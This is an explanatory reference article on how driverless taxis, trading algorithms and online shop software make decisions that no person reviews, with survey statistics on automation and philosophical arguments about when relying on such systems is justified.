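# Trusting automated decisions that no person reviews: driverless cars, algorithmic trading and online retail

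## How the three systems decide, and how often no person checks

An unreviewed decision is one that software makes and that takes effect before any person has looked at it. Driverless taxis, trading algorithms and the software of online shops make such decisions all day. The people who ride, invest and buy rely on these decisions, which means they act on the expectation that the software will work. Reliance becomes trust when people could be harmed and do not check each decision. The evidence on whether that trust is well placed is quite different for roads, markets and shops, partly because the three systems decide in such different ways.

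Here is one decision from each system. A robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) brakes for a pedestrian. A trading firm's program sends an order to buy 3,000 shares. A shop's website ranks running shoes for a customer who has typed a two-word search.

| | Robotaxi brakes | Program sends an order | Shop ranks products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Under a second in an emergency | Microseconds to minutes, depending on the strategy | A fraction of a second, while the page loads |
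| Who bears an error | Passengers and other road users | The firm or its clients; other traders too, if the order moves the price | The shopper, or a seller whose product drops out of sight |
| How soon the error shows | At once in a crash; a near miss may pass unnoticed | Seconds or minutes for a faulty order; months for a poor strategy | At once for an absurd result; perhaps never for a slightly worse one |

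### From input to action

The robotaxi's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan the street many times a second. In the sensing step, software turns the scans into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist" or "parked van". In the prediction step, it gives each moving object several possible paths over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb will probably wait but may step out. In the planning step, the software generates many possible paths for the car itself, gives each a penalty score based on collision risk, broken traffic rules, discomfort and delay, and sends the path with the lowest score to the steering and brakes. Then the cycle repeats. Some developers now train one large network to do most of this work, instead of using a separate program for each step.

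A driverless car can have less than a second to start braking. Suppose it is travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs v²/2a = 13.4²/14, or about 12.8 metres, to stop. The car covers the other 12.2 metres in 0.9 seconds, so the brakes must take effect within that time for it to stop before reaching the pedestrian.

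A trading algorithm decides the timing, price or size of orders without a person placing each one. It relies mostly on market data, meaning recent trades and the offers to buy and sell waiting at the exchange. From these it computes a signal, usually a price forecast. If a share costs £10.00, the forecast for the next minute is £10.04 and trading costs a penny a share, the expected gain is three pence a share. The program then sets the order size. The forecast alone might justify buying 5,000 shares, but if the firm lets the program hold at most 20,000 and it already holds 17,000, it can order only 3,000. Finally, risk limits can block the order before it goes out. They cap the order's value and the number of messages per second, and require the price to fall within a band around the last price. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, gave supervisors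 guidance on these pre-trade controls in 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) describes the controls as a way to stop erroneous orders from going out and to prevent malfunctions that could cause disorder in a market.

Many trading algorithms don't decide what to buy or sell. A pension fund that has decided to buy a million shares may use an execution algorithm to split the order into smaller trades over an afternoon, so as not to drive up the price. The software chooses only when to make each trade, after a person has chosen the purchase. Statistics on "algorithmic trading" usually combine these algorithms with ones that choose what to trade, so they don't show how often software makes that choice.

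An online shop's catalogue may contain millions of products, too many to examine closely while a page loads, so a fast program first selects a few hundred candidates that roughly match the search and the customer's history. A slower program then scores each candidate, using criteria the business chooses. Suppose shoe A has a 4% chance of selling and earns the shop £10, while shoe B has a 5% chance and earns £6. Ranking by likely sales puts B first, but ranking by expected profit puts A first, because 0.04 × £10 is 40 pence and 0.05 × £6 is 30 pence. The customer cannot tell from the list which calculation the shop used. After scoring, the software orders the candidates by score, inserts advertisements and perhaps removes near-duplicates.

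Pricing is also automatic, and often runs as a separate program. It uses rivals' prices, stock levels and recent sales to change prices, sometimes many times a day. The pricing and ranking programs affect each other, since a lower price makes a sale more likely and so moves the product up the list.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators use the image of a loop to describe a person's part in an automated decision. A person is *in the loop* if the software must wait for approval of each decision, *on the loop* if the software acts on its own while the person watches and can step in, and *out of the loop* if nobody approves or watches the decision as the software makes it. A decision can go unreviewed even with a person on the loop, because that person steps in only after the action has begun.

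Cars have a finer scale, from the engineering association SAE International, with six levels of driving automation. At level 0 a person does all the sustained driving, though the car may warn or brake in an emergency. At level 1 software handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the software does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4 no one has to be ready to take over, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop, but it can drive itself only in certain areas or conditions. A level 5 car would drive itself everywhere. A level 2 driver is on the loop, while the people on board a level 4 robotaxi, such as one run by Alphabet's company Waymo, are out of it.

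But robotaxi companies also employ people who sit at screens far from the car and help when it gets stuck. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the company does this "remote assistance". The staff do not continuously monitor the cars. They answer specific requests from the car's software, which can use or reject their advice.

The braking example shows why such staff cannot help decide what a car does in an emergency. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. If the return trip takes as long, question and answer spend 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit, not counting the time the employee needs to look at the picture. Staff numbers also limit how much a person can check. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and those cars gave more than 400,000 rides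 a week. The assistants worked a total of about 11,760 hours a week, so even if they did nothing but answer requests, each ride could have had at most 1.8 minutes of a person's attention on average.

That is an upper limit on time, so it doesn't show how many requests there were. It would allow ten ten-second answers on every ride, or a single longer answer on one ride in five. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their staff help, and all seven refused to say. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The companies replied that the cars can do all the driving safely without help, and that the software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey then urged federal safety officials to investigate, as Axios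 reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

One incident counts against the companies' assurance. Markey's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. So the advice matters, at least in slow situations, where the car has time to send a question. A person is close to being in the loop for those decisions, though the software may overrule that person. The remote assistant has no part in the car's other decisions. Because the software selects which decisions the assistant sees, the assistant never sees a mistake that the software doesn't register as a difficulty.

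Remote staff sometimes drive the car themselves. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. At Waymo, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only the Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. A person steering remotely makes the driving decisions, so a person does check that part of the trip. Delay also matters far more than when staff only give advice. Markey's office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. Neither research nor any federal standard has set a comparable threshold for advice. The companies that answered gave average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, but Tesla gave no figure.

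The trader who sets limits in the morning is hard to classify for a different reason. She fixes which shares the program may trade, how much it may hold and how much it may lose before it stops, so she approves a range of possible orders without approving any particular one. If she then goes to a meeting, she is out of the loop. If she stays at the screen with a button that halts the program, she is on the loop, but only for trouble that develops slowly enough for her to react. She might need five seconds to notice a problem and press the button, and a program that sends 200 orders a second will have sent 1,000 by then. During those five seconds she relies on the limits, and how well they work depends on what she could foresee that morning.

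An online shopper reviews the purchase, since nothing ships until she pays, but she doesn't review the ranking that decided which products she saw. That ranking took effect when the page loaded, and she sees perhaps twenty products and none of those that the software left out. She may reject a bad shoe at the top of the list without knowing that there is a better one on page nine. She also sees her own price but can't easily find out what it was an hour ago.

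These cases suggest asking three questions before accepting that "a human is in the loop": which decision does the person approve, what can they see, and how much time do they have? Even if the answers are good, the review may still miss errors, because people may approve decisions without checking them.

### Fixed rules, learned models and AI agents

The word "algorithm" covers both fixed rules and learned models. A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote and another person can read, such as "if a rival cuts its price, match it, but never go below £40". Its effect in any single case is easy to predict, although rules at two shops may react to each other in ways that neither author expected. In a learned model, the numbers that turn input into output come from training on data. Robotaxis use learned models to estimate whether a pedestrian will step out, and shops use them to estimate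 the chance of a sale. Nobody wrote down what such a model should do for a particular pedestrian or shoe, so an inspector learns little from reading the program and has to judge the model by its results on many examples.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of actions, such as searching, comparing and paying, to reach a goal someone has set. A ranking model only returns a score, whereas an agent with the goal "find me a hotel in Lisbon under £100" may open a dozen websites, discard some, fill in a form and reach a payment page by a route no one planned. Limits on an agent have to cover whole sequences of steps, and an early mistake can make every later step wrong. *The Mills Review*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, describes companies as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take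 them.

Most working systems combine learned models with fixed rules. In trading, for example, a learned model forecasts the share price and a fixed rule caps the order, while in online retail a model ranks the shoes and a rule stops the price from falling below cost. Markets were heavily automated well before the present wave of AI, though ESMA now refers to an extended use of AI in algorithmic trading and discusses it in its guidance. Reading a figure on "algorithms" as a figure on "AI", or the reverse, is badly misleading, and the available statistics make this mistake easy.

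### How much runs without a person

Of the three systems, driverless cars have the clearest figure. Waymo counts 271.3 million rider-only miles, driven with no human driver in the vehicle, through the end of June 2026, up from 170.7 million at the end of December 2025. The 100.6 million miles added in those six months make up 37% of the total. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of the total, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so even at the pace of the first half of 2026, Waymo's rider-only miles are less than one in 10,000.

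The definition is clear, but the count is Waymo's own and covers only that company. Miles count when the car has no human driver, whether or not it is carrying a passenger. The five areas add up to the full total, so any driverless miles elsewhere are missing. That may explain why the two totals imply about 3.9 million miles in an average week of early 2026, while Waymo wrote in February that its vehicles drove over four million a week. The weekly figure may also include trips with an employee at the wheel. A more serious gap for studying unreviewed decisions is that the count does not separate miles on which the car asked for remote advice from those on which it did not. The count measures how much the cars drove, and Waymo also uses it to calculate its crash rates.

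The share of trading done by algorithms depends on the market and on what one counts. At India's National Stock Exchange, algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of trading in the cash market (ordinary share dealing) by value up to the end of February 2025, according to an editorial in Business Standard (2025). People still did most of the trading there until the financial year 2023–24. In derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, algorithms had held the larger share for most of a decade. Moneycontrol's *Co-location based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* quotes a brokerage executive who attributes most algorithmic volume to institutions and to firms that trade with their own money. He says use by private investors has grown, but from almost nothing.

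In an older study of 100 actively traded stocks in nine European countries, ESMA attributed around 60% of orders but only 22% of the value traded to high-frequency trading, the fastest branch of algorithmic trading, according to WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report*. The shares differ because fast traders send many small orders and cancel a lot of them. These figures imply that an average high-frequency order led to less than a fifth as much trading as an average order from anyone else. The share of orders is the better guide to how many decisions no person reviews, while the share of value better shows how much money depends on them.

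Neither study is much evidence about American shares or currencies, where the venues and participants differ. The Indian figure of 54% also includes execution algorithms, so part of it consists of purchases that a fund manager chose and a program only timed.

British regulators have tried to measure autonomy by surveying firms. The Bank of England ran the fourth such survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), with the FCA and published it on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of 196 responding firms, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions on agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents in some form. The most common use, also at 80%, was to support people's decisions. Forty-six per cent of firms used agents that execute actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents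 with "conditional autonomy", which need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

The 2% that made headlines is only about two of the 105 firms. More importantly, broad autonomy covers far fewer cases than unreviewed decisions do. An agent that executes actions within preset rules is like the trading program after the trader has set her limits, because a person has approved the range and nobody needs to approve each action. An agent with conditional autonomy also acts alone when no condition applies. On the definition used here, the 46% is therefore a better estimate than the 2%, though the firms did not report how many decisions their agents make or how much depends on them. The categories overlap, so their percentages should not be added together.

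The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which surveyed 118 firms, found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses and fully autonomous decisions in 2%. The new survey also contains a 2%, but that is a share of firms, not of uses. A bank with fifty uses of AI, one of them fully autonomous, would have added one autonomous use out of fifty to the 2024 figures but would count as a whole firm in 2026. The matching percentages therefore don't show that the level of autonomy stayed the same. The 2024 figure is still the relevant one for the share of AI uses that decide without a person, though it is two years old.

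The surveys also rely on firms' descriptions of themselves, and the results describe the participants, not the sector, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Both the respondents and the questions changed between the surveys. Counting firms gives a small lender the same weight as a giant bank. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those with the highest stakes. If a few of those ten loosened their controls, the share of decisions without review could rise sharply while the share of firms barely changed.

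DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of firms in the survey expected to use agents for the most sensitive tasks, namely executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that summarises a Financial Times report, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, and concludes that people still control the trading decision. This restraint applies to AI, and agents above all, so it is consistent with machines handling half the trading on a large exchange. Conventional trading algorithms have sent orders without individual approval for years, and a firm that bars AI agents from trading may well still run many of them.

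Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% used AI agents and another 25% were running pilots, and that the uses included some trading-related activities. The gap between Britain's 80% and Hong Kong's 30% may be due more to the wording of the questions and the choice of firms than to how far finance in the two places has adopted agents.

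There is no comparable statistic for shopping by AI agents. The best statement on its extent comes from *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, while humans still carried out the transactions. She gave no count of purchases, so this is the informed judgement of an official who follows payments closely. It also describes the middle of 2026, in a field that changes within months. According to Legal 500, by October the FCA's testing programme for new products included several pilots of payments by agents, and four British regulators had issued a joint statement on personal agents that buy things for their users.

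Future figures on purchases "completed by an agent" will need a careful definition of that phrase. An agent may fill the basket and wait for the shopper to click, which keeps her in the loop. It may also pay by itself under a standing instruction; one of Breeden's examples is "refill my fridge". A customer who gives that instruction once, with a weekly budget, has done what the trader does in the morning, and the agent then chooses the milk, shop and price without her. Breeden thinks it unrealistic to expect a person in the loop for every action agents take. The 9% ceiling from the British survey is little guide to how quickly such purchases will spread, because the survey covers financial firms and leaves out many of the technology companies and merchants that Breeden says are working to automate the final step.

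## Arguments about what could justify trust

A customer who tells an AI agent to refill her fridge relies on choices she won't see until the groceries arrive. Philosophers disagree about what would make her trust reasonable. Some think a good track record is enough. Others want an explanation of how the system decides, or a person who will answer for its mistakes.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

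Much of the modern debate starts from the difference between trusting people and merely relying on them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier imagines that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of local shops. Customers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to motivate him to take precautions. If they also count on him to want them unharmed, they trust him. On this view, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, and breaking it can amount to betrayal, whereas mere reliance can only end in disappointment. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock, but they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he had slept in.

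Baier also points out that trusting someone gives them discretion, within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. The shopping agent also has discretion, for instance over the brand of milk, but a short instruction like "refill my fridge" doesn't specify where that discretion ends.

Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill complains that public debate focuses on trust and neglects trustworthiness. In a 2007 poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists, but these figures don't help anyone judge a particular doctor or journalist. She gives examples of both misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust: supposedly canny professionals gave billions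 to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine exposed children to measles. Similarly, the number of rides Waymo gives shows how widely people rely on its cars, not whether the cars are trustworthy. To place trust well, people need evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation in the matter at hand, and O'Neill warns that such evidence is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are.

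Good evidence can still mislead people, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which is rational given the evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that really is trustworthy. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has an excellent crash record and its operator installs a faulty update overnight. The first passenger of the morning is justified in trusting the car, but that trust isn't well-grounded.

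### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On his account, a person who trusts someone is confident that they will do a certain thing, believes they are competent to do it, is vulnerable if they fail, may then feel betrayed, and thinks they act from goodwill or from a commitment to her. AI can satisfy the first three of these conditions. But it feels no goodwill and can't bear responsibility for a broken commitment, so it can disappoint people but not betray them. Some philosophers hold a "rational" account, in which trust is just a well-reasoned prediction that the other will perform. Ryan thinks this describes reliance rather than trust. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, but he isn't trustworthy.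 More fundamentally, Ryan worries that calling a machine trustworthy draws attention away from the people responsible for it.

The philosophers Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion take the opposite side. In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to their critics, they observe that people ordinarily speak of trusting a well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's old wreck. Anyone who reserves trust for beings capable of betrayal has to explain why so many speakers are mistaken. Kelp and Simion's own account, which *Beyond the algorithm* summarises, treats trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil obligations. An artificial system's obligations come from its functions, both those its designer intended and those it has acquired through a history of success. This account works well for brakes but seems to work badly for a shop's ranking program. Such a program may have maximised the shop's profit for years,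 exactly as its designer intended, and so fulfil both kinds of function without giving the shopper any reason to trust it.

Someone who accepts that machines are the wrong object of trust can still trust the people behind them, as Ryan allows. On his account, a buyer on eBay relies on the website and its algorithms but trusts the company to protect her from fraud. But the company must then deserve her trust. *Before and beyond trust*, which concerns medical AI, objects that people have repeatedly given reasons for not trusting the corporations involved, and that asking them to trust anyway can backfire. It cites care.data, an English scheme for sharing patients' records. The customer of a large firm is often like Baier's shopper, who can count on a firm's fear of losing sales but has little evidence about its goodwill.

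Part of this dispute is about what "trust" means. Here it means only relying on something without checking it, at some risk of harm, so people can trust software. Ryan would call that reliance rather than trust, but his argument still matters for what makes it well placed, because if software can't answer for a failure, some person or company has to.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues hold in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that all trust in AI is "contractual", meaning that a user who has something to lose believes the system will keep to some contract, such as "stop for pedestrians in daylight on dry roads". They argue that nobody can say whether the trust makes sense unless the contract is explicit. They call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness caused it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses the same definition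 and adds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. For example, a passenger might trust a robotaxi because it has leather seats. If the car is safe, her trust is appropriate but not warranted, because she would trust it just as much if its brakes were worse.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a system's trustworthiness can cause a user to trust it. The user may see how the system behaves, or may follow its reasoning and find it sound. Philosophers disagree about justification along similar lines.

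### The argument from reliability

The best-developed case for relying on a good record is in *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018), which is about computer simulations in science. A simulation may involve more steps than any person could inspect in a lifetime. If a researcher has to check every step before believing the result, she can never be justified in believing it. The paper's answer, *computational reliabilism*, runs roughly as follows.

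1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs.
2. A computer simulation can be a reliable process even if no person can follow all its steps.
3. Researchers can establish from the outside that a particular simulation is reliable.
4. They must also have reasons to think that the methods they use for this are reliable.
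5. So researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following the calculation.

Premise 1 comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup today makes another likely tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck. Goldman requires the process to be reliable but doesn't require the believer to have evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek add the stricter Premise 4 because scientists and engineers have to defend their testing methods in practice.

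Premise 3 depends on four sources of evidence. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program computes the underlying model correctly, and validation compares the results with the world. Robustness analysis looks for results that several differently built models share. For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individual people and the other tracking connected subpopulations, produced very similar timings for the epidemic's peak, although the share of people affected was 5 to 10% higher in one than in the other. Researchers can also draw on the past successes and failures of the techniques they use, and on expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own.

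They think much of this extends to other uses of computers, but unreviewed decisions need a change to premise 1. A false result in a simulation harms nobody until someone acts on it, whereas a trading order takes effect at once. Suppose a program gains £1 on each of 999 orders and loses £5,000 on the next. It is right 99.9% of the time but loses £4,001 over the thousand orders. A process that takes actions should therefore count as reliable only if its errors are tolerable given the harm they do.

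A track record supports predictions only about similar situations, and *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust naive when it rests solely on the principle that the future will resemble the past. A robotaxi company that tests its software in a simulator also needs evidence that the simulator is reliable, and then evidence for the methods that produced that evidence. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where such a chain ends. In a company it probably ends when somebody senior decides that the checks are good enough, so the other three sources rest on that person's judgment, which is the weakest of the four.

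### The demand for reasons

The rival view is that nobody should rely on a decision unless someone can say why the system made it. Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek criticise, blames opacity on poor engineering and argues that well-designed software has parts that people can inspect and correct. His argument is plausible for software that follows fixed rules but much less so for large learned models. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, say that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. These systems have too many parts for anyone to examine, and some of what they have learned may correspond to nothing a person could interpret. This opacity is dangerous in practice because people who don't know what causes a system's errors can't set limits to prevent them.

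A more modest demand is for reasons that someone can test. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential choice by an AI agent should come with a condition that would have reversed it. For example, a trading program that buys at £10.00 could record that it would not have bought on a forecast of £10.01 or less, because trading costs would have used up the gain. An inspector can give the program a forecast of £10.01 and check whether it still sends the order. The inspector doesn't need to understand the model that made the original forecast. The test therefore leaves that forecast unexplained, but it can show that the recorded condition is false.

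Without such a test, explanations can do harm. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not it was right.

Two imaginary systems help to decide between these views. The first is a learned braking system that causes half as many injuries as human drivers on the same streets, although its engineers can't explain how it recognises a pedestrian who is about to step out. A passenger who rides with a human driver until she gets an explanation doubles her risk in the meantime, and that driver probably can't explain his split-second braking either. The argument from reliability is more convincing here, but the missing explanation matters when the first snow falls, because her evidence covers only dry streets and nobody can tell her whether anything the system has learned still applies.

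Suppose a shop has a fixed rule of matching rivals' prices down to £40. If the feed of rivals' prices is wrong for one product in ten, the staff may be able to explain every bad price fully, but a tenth of the prices are still bad. Their understanding helps them repair the feed, but it doesn't justify relying on the prices until they have done so.

It can, however, make a poor system useful. Jacovi and colleagues discuss a model that is right only half the time but in a pattern users can learn. It might, for example, judge 80% of salaried loan applicants correctly and 20% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. A loan officer who knows this can use it for the salaried applicants and ignore it for the rest. When no person reviews the decisions, nobody can ignore the system case by case, so someone has to use this knowledge to limit the system beforehand, as when a company keeps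 its robotaxis off roads where they drive badly.

A good record can justify relying on an automated system without an explanation of its decisions, but understanding how the system works helps people judge which situations the record applies to. Neither the record nor that understanding determines whose purposes a decision serves or who is accountable when it goes wrong.

### Five conditions

The five conditions below are a reconstruction from these arguments, made for this reference. None of the philosophers discussed here proposes them as a set. Reliance on unreviewed decisions is justified to the extent that there is good evidence for each of them:

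1. *Performance*: the decisions turn out at least as well as those of the alternative.
2. *Stability*: the system and its surroundings stay similar to those in which people gathered the evidence.
3. *Limited loss*: errors are bearable and do not strike many people at once.
4. *Shared aim*: the system pursues an aim that the person affected shares.
5. *Answerability*: someone answers for errors and can stop the system.

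People sensibly accept worse decisions to save time, so performance is not always indispensable. A shopper may prefer a mediocre ranking in one second to an excellent one after an hour's search, so the comparison has to include the time the alternative would take. But a pedestrian saves nothing when a robotaxi passes, so for him the comparison is only of risks. It is also hard to know whether a system performs as well as the alternative, because nobody sees what the alternative would have done in the same case. An average can conceal a group for whom the system does worse, like the self-employed loan applicants.

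Good systems improve by changing, and freezing a robotaxi's software would preserve its known faults. People need performance to hold up, and they could have that without stability if fresh evidence arrived with every change, but often it doesn't. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. The surroundings are even harder to keep stable, particularly in markets, where a successful strategy leads other traders to change theirs. Nobody can know in advance that future conditions will be similar enough to past ones, though people can watch for signs that they aren't.

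Limited loss matters even to someone who cares only about average results, because a true average includes rare disasters but the record may not. Imagine 1,000 cars, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, there is about one failure a day and the operator soon learns the rate. If they share a fault and all fail together, the average is the same, but there is a 69% chance (0.999³⁶⁵) that a whole year passes without any failure and the fleet looks perfect. Direct limits on loss are easier to verify. A program that may hold at most 20,000 shares bought at £10 can lose no more than £200,000 on them. But a firm can't use such a cap to predict what will happen if many other firms' programs sell at the same moment.

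The argument against requiring a shared aim is that self-interest is often enough. The political theorist Russell Hardin argued that trustworthy people take our interests into account because they want to keep their relationship with us. A shop that wants repeat customers has this sort of motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that someone can maintain a relationship while neglecting the other party's interests, as long as the other party doesn't know. For example, a shop that ranks profitable shoes above better ones may well keep its customers. The shared-aim condition requires only that the system pursue what its user wants from it, which is less than goodwill. Goodwill would be the wrong requirement, because people trust strangers without assuming it, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. The condition also applies only to people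 the system claims to serve. A trader on the other side of a deal knows that his interests are opposed to the system's, so he needs fair rules rather than a shared aim. Customers can't tell from a shop's list whether the system that produced it meets the condition.

Whether anyone is answerable for an automated system can affect whether it is reasonable to rely on it, even before anything goes wrong. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that keeps gathering articles and collecting payments after all record of its owner has vanished. It seems reasonable for readers to go on relying on a newsletter they can cancel. But if a car or a payment agent had no traceable owner, nobody would be there to repair a fault, warn other users or pay for the damage, and a good record would offer little comfort once the fault appeared. Fagan's example also shows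 that a responsible party may be impossible to find. He suggests giving ownership to whoever first takes control of such software, with bounties if necessary. The new owner would answer for later errors, but not for those already made.

### The responsibility gap and meaningful human control

Perhaps no one can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does, even when its owner is known. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent. If it then causes harm, blaming either of them would be unjust, and the machine can't be blamed.

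Ryan replies that makers of other products already have a duty to prevent harm, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disclaim a crash because its car decided for itself. It would be good if this duty made companies more cautious. The reply is persuasive about who should pay and who should fix the fault, because the company had full control over whether to put the car on the road and knew it couldn't predict everything the car would do. But Matthias was asking about blame, and a company that tested carefully and met an unforeseeable error may deserve none. Answerability as defined here requires a party that accepts the consequences and has the power to act on them, even if that party isn't to blame and regardless of what liability law adds.

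Meaningful human control is meant to prevent the gap. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. That theory holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Applied to machines, it requires that the system respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and that at least one of those people understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it.

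Both requirements can be met without a person in the loop. The trader who sets limits in the morning could have meaningful control from a meeting room if she understands the program and it stops when she would want it to. A colleague who clicks "approve" on every order might not have that control. Wood and Rebera similarly argue that a person in or on the loop may not understand the system well enough to control it.

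Critics find the idea of meaningful control vague, and even Liu and Xu call it more a philosophy of control than an actionable theory. To make it practical, they put online shopping suggestions in a middle tier of risk, where the AI proposes and human supervision is mandatory. No one can supervise a ranking while a page loads, so the rule must mean checking samples later, which is a much weaker safeguard. A ranking can also faithfully reflect the retailer's reasons and be overseen by staff who understand it well, yet still work against the customer. Meaningful control by the retailer therefore supports answerability but doesn't ensure that the retailer and customer share an aim.

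### Accurate decisions without legitimacy

John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decisions, those by which a state exercises power over people, are legitimate only if the people subject to them can take part in the procedure and understand it. Algorithms that nobody can follow reduce both participation and understanding, so a government could make more accurate decisions with them and still lose its claim to obedience. This resembles a familiar objection to rule by experts, that knowing best does not give anyone the right to decide.

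The objection applies least to trading. Firms join an exchange voluntarily and accept its rules, although savers whose pensions depend on the market have less choice. A shopper is hardly subject to one shop's ranking, because she can go to another. But if a dominant marketplace's ranking drops a small seller's product, she may lose her living under a rule she had no part in making and can't read. The marketplace's power over her is similar enough to a state's for the objection to have some force.

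The objection about legitimacy applies most directly to driverless cars. Pedestrians never agreed to share public roads with them, and the software weighs one person's risk against another's convenience. The best reply is that people can authorise a system without following each decision. Few people consider the timing of traffic lights illegitimate, even though nobody votes on it, because an elected authority is in charge of it. That reply works only if the authority knows what it is authorising, and the companies made this harder by refusing to tell Markey's office how often remote staff help their cars. Legitimacy is also separate from justified reliance, since a passenger could be fully justified in relying on a robotaxi that her city had no right to allow on the street.

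## Tests before release

The first person to ride in a new driverless car has no crash record to go by, so her evidence that it performs at least as well as a human driver has to come from the developer's earlier tests. The same is true for the first orders from a new trading program or the first page from a new ranking program. Developers run these tests on situations they have invented, staged or saved from the past. The tests put few people at risk, but the results depend heavily on which situations the developer included and how many versions it tried before reporting the best one.

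### Simulated and staged driving

In a scenario simulation, engineers draw a road and script the other road users, and the driving software controls a simulated car among them. The engineers might have a van pull out 30 metres ahead, then run the scene again at 25 metres and at 20. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for Waymo's service in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo compares the software's results with those of a reference model, a simulated driver that reacts like a sober person watching the road.

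The reference model starts each emergency from the position and speed that the Waymo software had chosen, so if a new version approaches a junction differently, the benchmark changes too. One new release, which slowed down in some scenes instead of driving past, had more simulated collisions than its predecessor. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious, found that the release still met its criteria against the reference model, and changed nothing. That decision may well have been right, but passing the test shows only that the car reacts well enough from a position that a human driver might never have got into.

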